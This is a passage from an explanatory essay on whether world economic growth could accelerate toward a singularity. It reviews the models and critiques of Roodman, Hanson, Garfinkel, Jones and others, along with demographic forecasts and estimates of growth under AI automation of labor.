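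Solow's model has the same problem. Its labor force grows by exactly n·L a year, and if that were n·L^1.01, the labor force would become infinite in finite time. Growiec (2010) traces the knife-edge to the assumption of exponential growth, whatever model produces it. Making an input exogenous only moves the exact parameter value into an equation that the model doesn't explain. The best defense of Solow's version is that people have children, so births are naturally proportional to population. For this reason, the economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the most plausible source of steady growth. But the rate of population growth has changed a great deal.

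Growiec later extended the argument, but the extension makes it weaker support for an explosion. *Knife-Edge Conditions in the Modeling of Long-Run Growth Regularities* shows that requiring growth to follow any regular curve, such as the S-shaped logistic curve, imposes at least one knife-edge condition, so an exact hyperbola is no more natural than an exact exponential. Roodman's model explodes under a wide range of parameter values and grows steadily at only one. That comparison favors divergence only if the parameters stay fixed for the whole period, and Growiec finds that an arbitrarily small change to some parameter can always overturn a model's long-run predictions. Christian Groth and two colleagues also describe less dramatic alternatives to steady growth, a range of paths between exponential growth and complete stagnation.

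### What the model's assumptions build in

In a Cobb-Douglas function, more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. If capital has an exponent of 0.3, a thousandfold increase in capital raises output eightfold even if no other input changes. A critic could reasonably suspect that this generous assumption causes the model's explosive growth.

The acceleration in the worked example comes from non-rival ideas, not from the Cobb-Douglas form. The inputs there grow in step, so none becomes scarce, and output would go from 1 to 4 to 36 under any production function that has constant returns to the ordinary inputs and multiplies the result by technology. The Cobb-Douglas form matters once an input falls behind. Fixed natural resources slow Roodman's economy only a little because their exponent is always 0.1. If other inputs were poor substitutes for them, more capital and labor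 would eventually add almost nothing to output, and R would in effect fall toward zero. The economy would then be unstable only if φ_A were above zero, so that each advance made the next one easier. Tasks that only people can do could hold growth back in the same way.

In one of Solow's examples, capital can replace labor more readily than under Cobb-Douglas. If people save enough, capital per worker rises without limit and output permanently outgrows the labor force, even with no technical progress. The growth rate still settles at a constant, so easy substitution alone does not produce an explosion. Roodman describes his assumptions about production and reinvestment as plausible but rigid, and acknowledges that his analysis of growth rates does not carry over neatly to more general production functions.

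Apart from adjustments for technology, Roodman's model keeps the share of output invested in each input constant, however rich the economy becomes. In his illustration, capital gets 25 percent and technology 2.5 percent. But people would respond to an explosion, and might even see it coming. They could put more into research because it had become so profitable, which would speed up the explosion, or decide that they had enough and consume the gains, which could prevent it. Roodman concedes that constant shares may do little harm in a model that settles into steady growth, where conditions stop changing, but are a more serious flaw in one that diverges.

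Roodman traces the infinite output to a further simplification. The model uses calculus, so innovation happens in infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. Only this lets output pass every limit by a fixed date, which Solow distinguished from passing any limit eventually. Real inventions take time to adopt. In the worked example, where each step lasts a generation, output never becomes infinite, but it grows 49-fold in the third generation alone.

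## The case that history is a series of separate growth periods

World output grew by less than 0.1 percent a year between 1 CE and 1500, and by about 3 percent a year since 1900. The growth rate may have stayed roughly constant for hundreds of thousands of years, jumped when people began to farm, stayed roughly constant again, and jumped a second time with the Industrial Revolution. If so, a single smooth curve fitted to the whole record averages over periods that had little in common, and extending it is a poor way to predict when the next change will come.

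### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson models the world economy as a combination of several "growth modes", each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. A fast mode can exist for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. Suppose an old economy worth 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new one worth 1 doubles every 15 years. After 75 years, the new economy is only 3 percent of the total. After 150 years it is nearly half, and after 225 years it is more than 95 percent, so total growth has risen close to the new rate.

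Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BCE to 2000 CE, mostly De Long's. When he simply added the modes together he needed four of them, including one with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. He therefore preferred a version with three modes, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

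output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher a makes the switch sharper, as when a new way of living replaces an old one. An a close to zero makes the switch slower, as when the old and new ways help each other. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. These estimates are plausible because farmers and hunters competed for land, while better farming freed workers for industry.

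| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Speed compared with the previous mode | Increase in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 times | more than 590-fold |

Hanson projects the next mode by assuming that the next jump in speed will be about as large as the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and dividing it by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. He also uses a jump from before human history. The largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, and the hunting mode was about 150 times faster. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of 2.1 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. In the abstract of his December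 2000 version, Hanson is more cautious, claiming only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

His dates for the change vary much more. If the industrial mode had lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1996 or 1976. Using the growth in animal brains instead gives 2072, and a different way of counting each mode's growth gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

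### What two transitions can support

Only two of Hanson's three jumps are changes in the growth of output, since brain size is not output. His estimates of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks are also close only under one way of combining the modes. In the four-mode version, the same method gives possible doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. Both versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, so the data give little reason to prefer weeks to years.

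Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. But both versions of his growth-mode model have eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three, so his model should fit better even if growth was smooth. Predicting data that was not used to fit the model is a harder test. Using data up to 1900, the four-mode version forecast a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in Hanson's data. His preferred version forecast only a 22-fold rise, because it put the transition to industry in 2060.

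Another problem with the preferred version is that, like Roodman's smooth curve, it predicts faster growth than the world has had. Its industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of 11 percent a year. If the farming and industrial modes became equal in 2020, growth should then have been halfway between their rates, at 5.5 percent. Actual growth is about 3 percent, or about 3.7 percent with De Long's allowance for new goods, which Hanson's data include.

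The evidence for the hunting mode is weaker still. Hanson starts with 10,000 people 2 million years ago, but Roodman points out that this estimate, which comes from genetic evidence, covers only the breeding population from which modern people descend. For 750,000 BCE, Hanson uses half a million, from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman found that the land area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million, and Weiss readily assumed that the mistake was his. The higher figure exceeds the usual estimate of 4 million people at the start of farming, so there would have been no steady growth between those dates.

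Roodman also objects that the model, taken literally, implies that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. In the four-mode version, the industrial mode halves every 15 years going back in time, which puts world industrial output in 1 CE at far less than a trillionth of a cent. Hanson's own explanation is more believable. He suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

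That explanation brings his view closer to the smooth one. Output grew about 480-fold during the hunting era before farming took over with growth 246 times faster, and about 190-fold during the farming era before industry took over with growth 144 times faster. Measured across whole modes, the scale effect B is therefore about 0.9. Roodman notes that if such jumps continued, they would also end in a singularity, since each mode would be much shorter than the last. The remaining disagreement is over whether growth speeds up between jumps and whether there will be more jumps.

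### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel tested what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1). His alternative is a single transition around the Industrial Revolution. He found very little support for the hypothesis. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend.

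Fitting the equation to the whole record cannot show whether growth accelerated steadily, because a single jump in the growth rate is enough to make B positive. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by 2 percent a year ever since, the fitted B would still be above zero. Garfinkel therefore used only population data up to 1700, before the jump, and estimated that B lies roughly between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth.

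When he added the data one point at a time, B did not become clearly positive until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made B clearly positive for most end dates, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong number, since any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed, explaining that he had begun with B = 1 and never fully revised the document. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out accelerating growth before 1700, and its upper end is just below Roodman's 0.55 for output.

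Roodman also complained that Garfinkel had not specified how random errors behave. Any curve can fit any history if one attributes every miss to chance, so a fair comparison needs an explicit account of chance. Hanson's model doesn't provide one either. But Roodman's own model fails his tests for independent errors, and he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past.

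In the longest reply, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that continuous but irregular acceleration is the simpler assumption, and that the data since 1500, the most reliable part of the record, fit three exponentials very badly. Garfinkel answered that growth during a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration. The centuries after 1500 were also unusual, because potatoes and maize from the Americas let the Old World feed more people.

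They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial societies, including their energy sources, schooling and use of organized research. Christiano thought a long list weakens the case for a jump, because if many separate things affect growth, it should change gradually unless something makes them all change together. Garfinkel pointed to the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised English wages, that high wages and cheap coal made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and that the resulting growth then sustained itself. Allen's account would explain how several changes could arrive together, but the trade boom itself would still need explaining.

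Garfinkel and Christiano ended with similar views. Garfinkel considered the two readings at least comparably plausible, and Christiano's conclusion from history alone was "maybe, maybe not". The data from before 1500 are too poor to show which reading is right.

### How uncertain the early figures are

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. Published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman explains that they agree partly because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

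A database that climate researchers use gives a better idea of the uncertainty in population estimates. It puts the possible error at 1 percent for 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for 1 CE and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. An error of 100 percent means the true population could be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate. It doesn't give the probability that the truth lies within these ranges.

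Roodman's median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050 when he shifted all his output figures by amounts based on these ranges, but an error in one early figure can matter more. In his series, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064 percent a year from 1 CE to 1500, an acceleration of about 70 percent. If the population in 1 CE was 252 million instead of 168 million, an increase of 50 percent that is well within the database's range, the two rates become 0.041 and 0.037 percent and the acceleration disappears. Christiano, who defends the smooth reading, accepted that errors of this size could remove the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

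Radiocarbon dates give archaeologists independent evidence of population growth. More people leave behind more charcoal, bones and other remains, so the number of dated finds from a period roughly indicates its population. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* puts long-term population growth at 0.04 percent a year for most of the past 12,000 years, a doubling about every 1,700 years. Yakovenko gets a similar rate from conventional population estimates for 10,000 to 3000 BCE, and finds that growth was close to exponential in that period and faster than exponential afterwards.

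A constant growth rate over thousands of years fits the view that history consists of separate periods. But the radiocarbon study also found that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foraging societies of the same time. This counts against Hanson's estimate that the farming mode grew 246 times as fast as the hunting mode. Something other than farming, such as the warmer climate after the last ice age, may have raised growth in both kinds of society.

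Regional radiocarbon series look much less steady. Garfinkel found that most show short bursts of growth, often followed by flat or falling population. Archaeologists often attribute the bursts to the start of intensive farming. Christiano doubts that the method can track growth while people are changing how they live and what they make, since the amount of datable material could change even if the population did not. Garfinkel himself estimated about a one-in-three chance that these series are almost useless for this question.

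### When sustained growth began

Written records offer firmer evidence, at least for England. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity, because plague made workers scarce and so raised pay without any improvement in technology. After adjusting for changes in population, they found that productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by 2 percent a decade until 1800, and by 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

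More than three centuries of no growth followed by a lasting rise suggest a change of period, but not decisively. Growth of 0.05 percent a year would have raised productivity by only about a fifth between 1250 and 1600, which may be hard to distinguish from zero when plague was changing wages so much. England was also a small part of the world economy, and the rise in growth from 2 to 5 percent a decade is itself an acceleration.

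The estimates also changed between drafts. The 2021 abstract, reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave growth of 4 percent a decade from 1600 to 1810. A 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues gave 3 percent from 1600 to 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. The 1600 starting date stayed the same in every revision, so it is more trustworthy than the rates.

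Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, rather than to faster productivity growth. This fits the theory of instability, in which a fixed input such as land holds growth back less as its share in production falls.

Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds several breaks instead of one. He argues that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Within each period the percentage growth rate therefore falls, unlike in Hanson's model. According to the blog The Roots of Progress, Philippon suggests that such breaks may occur at random, with a chance of 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which implies a 39 to 63 percent chance of another in the next century. The blog's author finds this unsatisfying because long-run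 growth has probably been faster than exponential, which breaks of equal size at a constant average rate would not produce.

### What each reading implies for the next acceleration

If growth has followed one noisy trend, further acceleration is the default, and anyone who expects growth to stay at 3 percent has to explain why the trend ended. The slowdown since the 1960s is then evidence against the trend. If history is instead a series of separate periods, the slowdown is only weak evidence about the next jump, because growth need not rise within a period. Steady growth before 1700, for example, would not have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

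Garfinkel argued that even someone convinced by the separate-periods reading could reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent, since growth has already jumped twice. His estimate doesn't specify when the jump would happen. Holden Karnofsky uses the long record to argue that this century could be exceptional, but in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he concedes there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. He considers Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess and thinks his own argument would survive in a somewhat weaker form.

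The estimated chance of a jump this century depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, or a chance of less than 2 percent per century. Hanson's modes contain two jumps in about 26 doublings, and an economy growing at 3 percent doubles about 4.3 times in a century, which gives a chance of 28 percent. Counting in doublings makes more sense if larger economies have more opportunities to find a faster way to grow, but that is close to what the smooth reading assumes. With only two jumps to count, the usual 95 percent range around the 28 percent estimate runs from 4 to 70 percent.

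## The case that growth will stay steady or slow down

Economists who leave advanced AI aside usually expect world economic growth to stay near its current rate or slow down. They cite two centuries of nearly steady growth in the leading economies, and a theory that future growth depends on how many people are available to do research.

### Two centuries at the frontier

A frontier economy is among the most productive in the world, so it cannot grow by copying others. The United States has long been at or near the frontier, and its income per person has grown 1.7 percent a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years. World output rose about a hundredfold over the same two centuries. If American incomes had followed Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, that rise would have multiplied their growth rate by about twelve.

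Countries behind the technological frontier can grow much faster by adopting existing technology, but this advantage shrinks as they catch up. Roodman cites Japan, whose rapid growth turned out to be temporary. Part of today's 3 percent world growth comes from countries that are still catching up, so on this view the world cannot sustain that rate.

### Growth that depends on the number of researchers

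In the first models of research-driven growth, which Paul Romer and others published around 1990, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of people having ideas, so doubling that number would permanently double the growth rate. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a version in which each idea makes the next one harder to find. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research drives growth inside the model, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which usually comes from outside it.

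Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a simplified form:

Y = A^σ·N

growth rate of A = α·N^λ·A^(−β)

Y is output, A is technology and N is population. Everyone in this version can have ideas while working, so N is also the number of researchers. The constant α is their productivity, and λ accounts for duplicated effort, since two people may find the same thing. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and it is in effect zero in the models of 1990. Jones sets σ to 1, which makes income per person equal to A.

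One pair of values that Jones takes from the evidence is λ = 1 and β = 3. Each doubling of technology then means that it takes eight times as many researchers to keep technology improving at the same percentage rate. (In Roodman's notation, β is 1 − φ_A, so this corresponds to a φ_A of −2, somewhat milder than his estimate of −3.) For technology to grow steadily, the number of researchers has to grow three times as fast as technology does:

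long-run growth of income per person = growth in the number of researchers / 3

Income per person eventually grows by 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, and by a third of a percent if that number grows by 1 percent.

In the model, growth slows when technology gets ahead of this path, because further ideas become harder to find, and picks up when technology falls behind. More spending on research therefore raises income without permanently raising growth. Doubling the share of people who do research would speed up growth for a while and eventually leave income 26 percent higher. These results hold for any β above zero, but steady growth still requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially, so the model replaces a knife-edge assumption about β with one about population.

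### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The evidence for a positive β comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers. Across the industries, products and firms in the study, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Keeping up the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips has therefore fallen by about 94 percent, halving roughly every decade. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that also found falling research productivity outside the United States.

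Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier draft, objects to measuring progress by its exponential growth rate. Chip density had by then doubled about 25 times, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first. It seems odd to call ideas "harder" to find when each researcher achieves so much more in absolute terms, and nothing requires progress to be exponential.

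For chips, the objection is a good one. An 18-fold increase in researchers over 25 doublings means that each doubling needed only about 12 percent more researchers than the last, which is a β of about 0.17. If each researcher always added the same absolute amount, β would be 1. So ideas for improving chips got harder to find quite slowly relative to the progress made. But the economy-wide β is 3, which means that a doubling of technology cuts even the absolute gain per researcher to a quarter. This figure is harder to measure, because technology as a whole has no unit like transistors per chip and economists have to infer it from output statistics. Still, it supports the case for a slowdown more than Moore's Law does.

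Harder ideas alone do not stop growth from accelerating, as Roodman's model showed, as long as better technology also leads to more people.

### Fewer births and the "Empty Planet"

The demographic transition broke the link between higher output and faster population growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this the cancellation of the singularity. Machines made up for some of the lost labor, but they didn't produce new ideas.

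The UN projects that population growth will slow further, from 0.83 percent in 2026 to 0.5 percent by 2046, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN now puts the chance of a population peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier. These figures date from 2024. [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* reports that budget cuts have delayed the next revision until 2027.

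The population peak could come sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the UN has missed recent falls in births in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their estimate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, just under the 2.20 needed to keep world population stable. They expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's main projection has it peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084. They concede that 2.19 and 2.20 are too close to tell apart. Their better argument is that the UN has kept lowering its projection for 2100, from 11.2 billion people in the 2015 edition to 10.2 billion in the 2024 edition. But the UN's longer record is good. [Re]Group notes that the UN's 1984 prediction of when the population would reach eight billion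 was correct to within a few months.

World population totals may understate the problem for research. Jones argues that the relevant population is that of all the countries producing ideas, because ideas spread across borders. Those countries tend to have low birth rates. The UN expects China, for example, to shrink from 1.4 billion people to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

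Jones examines what happens in his model if population declines permanently. The table shows three economies over a century, calculated from his equations with λ = 1 and β = 3. In each, income initially grows 1 percent a year.

| Population | Income growth after 100 years | Income per person (start = 1) | Total output (start = 1) | Income in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 0.44% | 1.83 | 4.98 | Rises without limit, at 0.33% a year |
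| Constant | 0.25% | 1.59 | 1.59 | Rises without limit, ever more slowly |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.13% | 1.43 | 0.52 | Never passes 1.59 |

Unlike a small but stable population, a shrinking one can only ever do a finite amount of work. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, all the work it will ever do equals what today's population would do in a century. Invention can therefore never get further than a constant population would take it in 100 years, which is why 1.59 appears twice in the table. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Living standards level off while the population falls toward zero, so world output slowly falls toward zero too.

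With other plausible values for λ and β, income levels off at up to 90 percent above its starting point. Even if ideas never got harder to find, it would level off at 170 percent above. Spreading the existing machines over fewer people would not sustain growth either, because machines wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year, faster than the population is likely to shrink. If people also forgot knowledge at a constant rate, living standards would eventually decline.

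More births could prevent this, but Jones finds that a society can wait too long to raise its birth rate. A child benefits everyone else partly through the ideas they may have, but when a small population has inherited a large stock of knowledge, a few more people add almost nothing to it. In his calibration, once technology grows by less than about 0.1 percent a year, even a planner seeking the best outcome for each generation would let the population decline.

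Jones says his results are not a forecast. The UN's main projection is that the world will have more people in 2100 than today, so the Empty Planet is a distant prospect. For this century, the relevant conclusion is the weaker one that research can't rely on a growing supply of people for much longer.

### What long-run forecasts expect

Climate economists need growth forecasts that reach a century ahead because future emissions depend on future output. They have produced the most careful estimates of future growth, assuming the recent past is a good guide.

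*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combined a survey of experts with a statistical method that picks out slow trends in past growth. Its median forecast is that world income per person will grow 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Studies of climate damage had assumed much less uncertainty.

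Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, forecast growth using data on income per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They removed business cycles and other fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, then modelled each country's income as moving around a shared world trend. They expect world income per person to grow by 2.0 percent a year over the next 100 years, with a two-in-three chance that the rate is between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. For the United States, the range is 0.7 to 2.6 percent. They expect China to slow to the pace of the world trend, and Singapore, which is already very rich, to grow by only 1.4 percent a year.

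Under the UN's main projection, population would grow by about 0.3 percent a year between now and 2100, which would bring output growth to about 2.3 percent a year. Even at the top of the two-in-three range, output would grow only slightly faster than it does now.

The model handles catch-up growth well. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own history alone, South Korea ended up more than six times as rich as the United States after a century. Pooling the countries avoids this, because the histories of richer countries show that such fast growth fades. Defenders of steady growth could say that extrapolating the hyperbolic curve makes the same mistake for the whole world, because it treats a fast transition as a permanent trend.

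One weakness of the forecasts is that their data start in 1900, after the Industrial Revolution, and so contain no jump in growth like the one between farming and industry. The width of the forecast range also depends heavily on how far the world's trend growth rate can drift. Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data provide very little information about this, so the range mostly reflects an assumption they made before looking at the data. When they assumed more drift, the range widened and the median fell, because growth in rich countries had slowed in the last 25 years of the record.

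The dispute about explosive growth is over how far trend growth can change. If the estimate by Christensen and colleagues were treated as a bell curve, average growth of 10 percent a year would lie seven standard deviations above the median, which would make it all but impossible. That result deserves no more trust than Roodman's 10^−69 chance that output never explodes, because both depend on the assumption that the process behind the data will not change. The forecasts are a good guide to a century in which people still do the research and most other work.

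### Steady growth also needs an explanation

The forecasts are inconsistent with the theory. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as world population, at 0.83 percent a year, the semi-endogenous formula would give long-run income growth of less than 0.3 percent a year. The forecasters expect seven times as much.

Jones attributes most of the gap to temporary sources of growth. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* relays his estimate that they contributed about 1.7 points of the 2 percent annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s. One such source is the rising share of people in research, which cannot go above 100 percent. The remaining 0.3 points are about what the formula gives for population growth of 1 percent. On this account, growth has been steady only because the country kept drawing on sources that will run out. They may last a long time,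 though. Jones notes that poverty in China and India, and barriers to women, have kept talented people out of research who could still enter it.

Roodman replies that American growth should not have been steady, because the country's population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s. In the formula, that fall cuts population's contribution to income growth from about 1 percentage point to 0.2. To keep the total at 1.7 percent, the contribution of the temporary sources would have had to rise from 0.7 points to 1.5, about as fast as population's contribution fell. That coincidence is less striking if ideas from other countries also count, because the number of researchers abroad was rising. Even so, the theory gives no reason to expect steady growth over these two centuries, though it allows for it.

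Roodman therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that the steady period is a roughly century-long interruption of a longer acceleration, and equally hard to rule out that it is a transition to growth that keeps slowing. Falling birth rates make the slowdown the more likely of the two, provided that new ideas continue to come from people.

Jones makes that condition explicit, allowing that automation and AI could improve the production of ideas enough for living standards to keep rising while population falls. Alexander goes further and suggests that AI could let money produce more researchers, as food once produced more people. In the semi-endogenous equation, N would then rise with output instead of with births. If growth stopped accelerating because greater wealth no longer produced more people, machines that can do people's work might make it accelerate again.

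## The case that AI restarts the acceleration by replacing workers

For more than a century, rich economies have been able to turn extra output into more machines but not more people. If AI and robots could do any job, a company could expand its workforce by buying more of them. Labor would then be what economists call accumulable, meaning that spending output on it increases its stock. Growth could speed up as a result, even if research stayed as difficult as it is now.

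### Labor that an economy can buy

Davidson set out this argument in 2021 while examining whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She had estimated an 80 percent chance that AI able to speed up world growth about tenfold would arrive by 2100, and he found no strong reason to dismiss it. Models in which ideas drive growth explain the long acceleration before the demographic transition, and AI systems could make up for the slower population growth that followed. Many models built to explain recent steady growth also predict an explosion once machines can replace workers. Growth has also sped up before, which is evidence that doesn't depend on either kind of model. The models predict an explosion only if AI substitutes very well for people, and the ideas feedback loop requires this in research as well as production.

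In Roodman's model, growth becomes unstable once labor can be accumulated through investment, even if research is as difficult as the American data suggest. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach the same conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, they find that the combined exponent of the ordinary inputs that grow with investment must exceed 0.68 for this to happen. In Roodman's illustration, it is 0.9 once labor is included.

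Even after crossing the threshold, an economy growing at 3 percent would be about 185 years from infinite output with these figures. For output to explode within decades, initial growth would have to be faster, which depends on how cheaply the economy can produce machine workers.

### The arithmetic of self-replicating capital

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with machines that can replace workers completely. If technology is also fixed, capital is the only input that matters in the long run, and

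growth rate = saving rate × (output / capital) − depreciation rate

Suppose people save and invest 25 percent of output, the capital stock is worth three years' output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. With these numbers, full automation would leave growth about where it is today.

For output to grow 30 percent a year, annual investment has to equal 35 percent of the capital stock. At today's saving rate, annual output would have to be 1.4 times the capital stock, about four times the present ratio. Higher saving alone can't produce 30 percent growth, because even investing all output would raise growth to only 28 percent.

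Improving technology could raise growth to 30 percent a year, because each machine would then produce more machines. This would take about 72 years if output per unit of capital rose by 2 percent a year, or about 15 years if it rose by 10 percent a year.

Today's ratio of output to capital is a poor guide to an automated economy, though, because people still supply the labor. Machine workers would be part of the capital stock, so the ratio would depend on what they cost. Erdil and Besiroglu model this with a Cobb-Douglas function fitted to American output, capital and employment in 2019, giving labor an exponent of 0.7. The table uses their model with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation.

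| Cost of a machine that does one worker's job | Annual output per dollar of capital | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $3.27 | 77% |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 33% |
| $30,000 | $0.93 | 18% |
| $50,000 | $0.65 | 11% |
| $115,000 | $0.36 | 4.1% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 2.6% |

The 30 percent threshold falls at about $17,000 per worker, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000. They started with the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, and divided it by how much computing a dollar of hardware could do. They also assumed that AI software would use hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

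The result is very sensitive to these inputs. *GATE* (Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) later gave a less favorable figure for Nvidia's H100, the chip used in the original estimate. The chip costs about $30,000 and does about 10^15 calculations a second, so each worker would need a whole chip, and growth would be 18 percent. If the brain does 10^16 calculations a second, at the high end of Carlsmith's estimates, the original method gives $150,000 per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that cost.

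They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs on the order of $100,000. Adding one to a $15,000 computer brings the total to $115,000, and in that row of the table growth is hardly above today's. Many jobs don't require a body, but an economy also needs physical work.

Prices may fall a lot before such AI exists. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would fall to a tenth of its current level in just over eight years. Software could become more efficient than the brain, and a company could copy its best system instead of hiring people of mixed ability. Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them.

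Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software matched the brain, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, the chips could run 165 million virtual researchers, as many as there are American workers, in about three and a half years.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if all capital lost 30 percent of its value each year, the saving rate would have to reach about 40 percent to keep growth explosive. Some East Asian countries have saved at that rate.

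Automation could change the saving rate, since wages now finance part of investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when the income from machines becomes large enough to finance further automation without workers' savings. Rapid automation could stall before that point because it cuts the wages that still help finance it. If saving fell from 25 to 15 percent, growth in the $15,000 row would drop from 33 to 18 percent. But Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off wages save less than people who live off capital, so a shift of income to owners of capital could raise saving.

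### Which assumptions lead to a singularity

Capital can drive growth even if machines replace workers imperfectly. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Between capital and labor it is below one today, so the scarcer input limits output. If it were above one, plentiful capital could keep raising output even if the number of workers never changed. Trammell and Korinek examine what happens if AI raises the elasticity above one.

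| What AI automates | Technology and resources | Long-run growth | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology fixed | Exponential, at a rate set by saving and machine productivity | Falls to zero |
| Production | Technology improves at a constant rate | Growth rate itself rises exponentially | Falls to zero |
| Production | Technology improves at a constant rate, natural resources fixed | Exponential, but much faster than today | Falls to zero |
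| Production and research | Ideas get harder to find | Usually hyperbolic, with a singularity | Falls to zero |

In the second row, growth might rise from 5 to 10 to 20 percent at equal intervals. Output soon becomes enormous but is still finite at every date. For a singularity, extra output must also speed up technological progress. If machines can do both production and research, the model produces a singularity no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as resources aren't a constraint.

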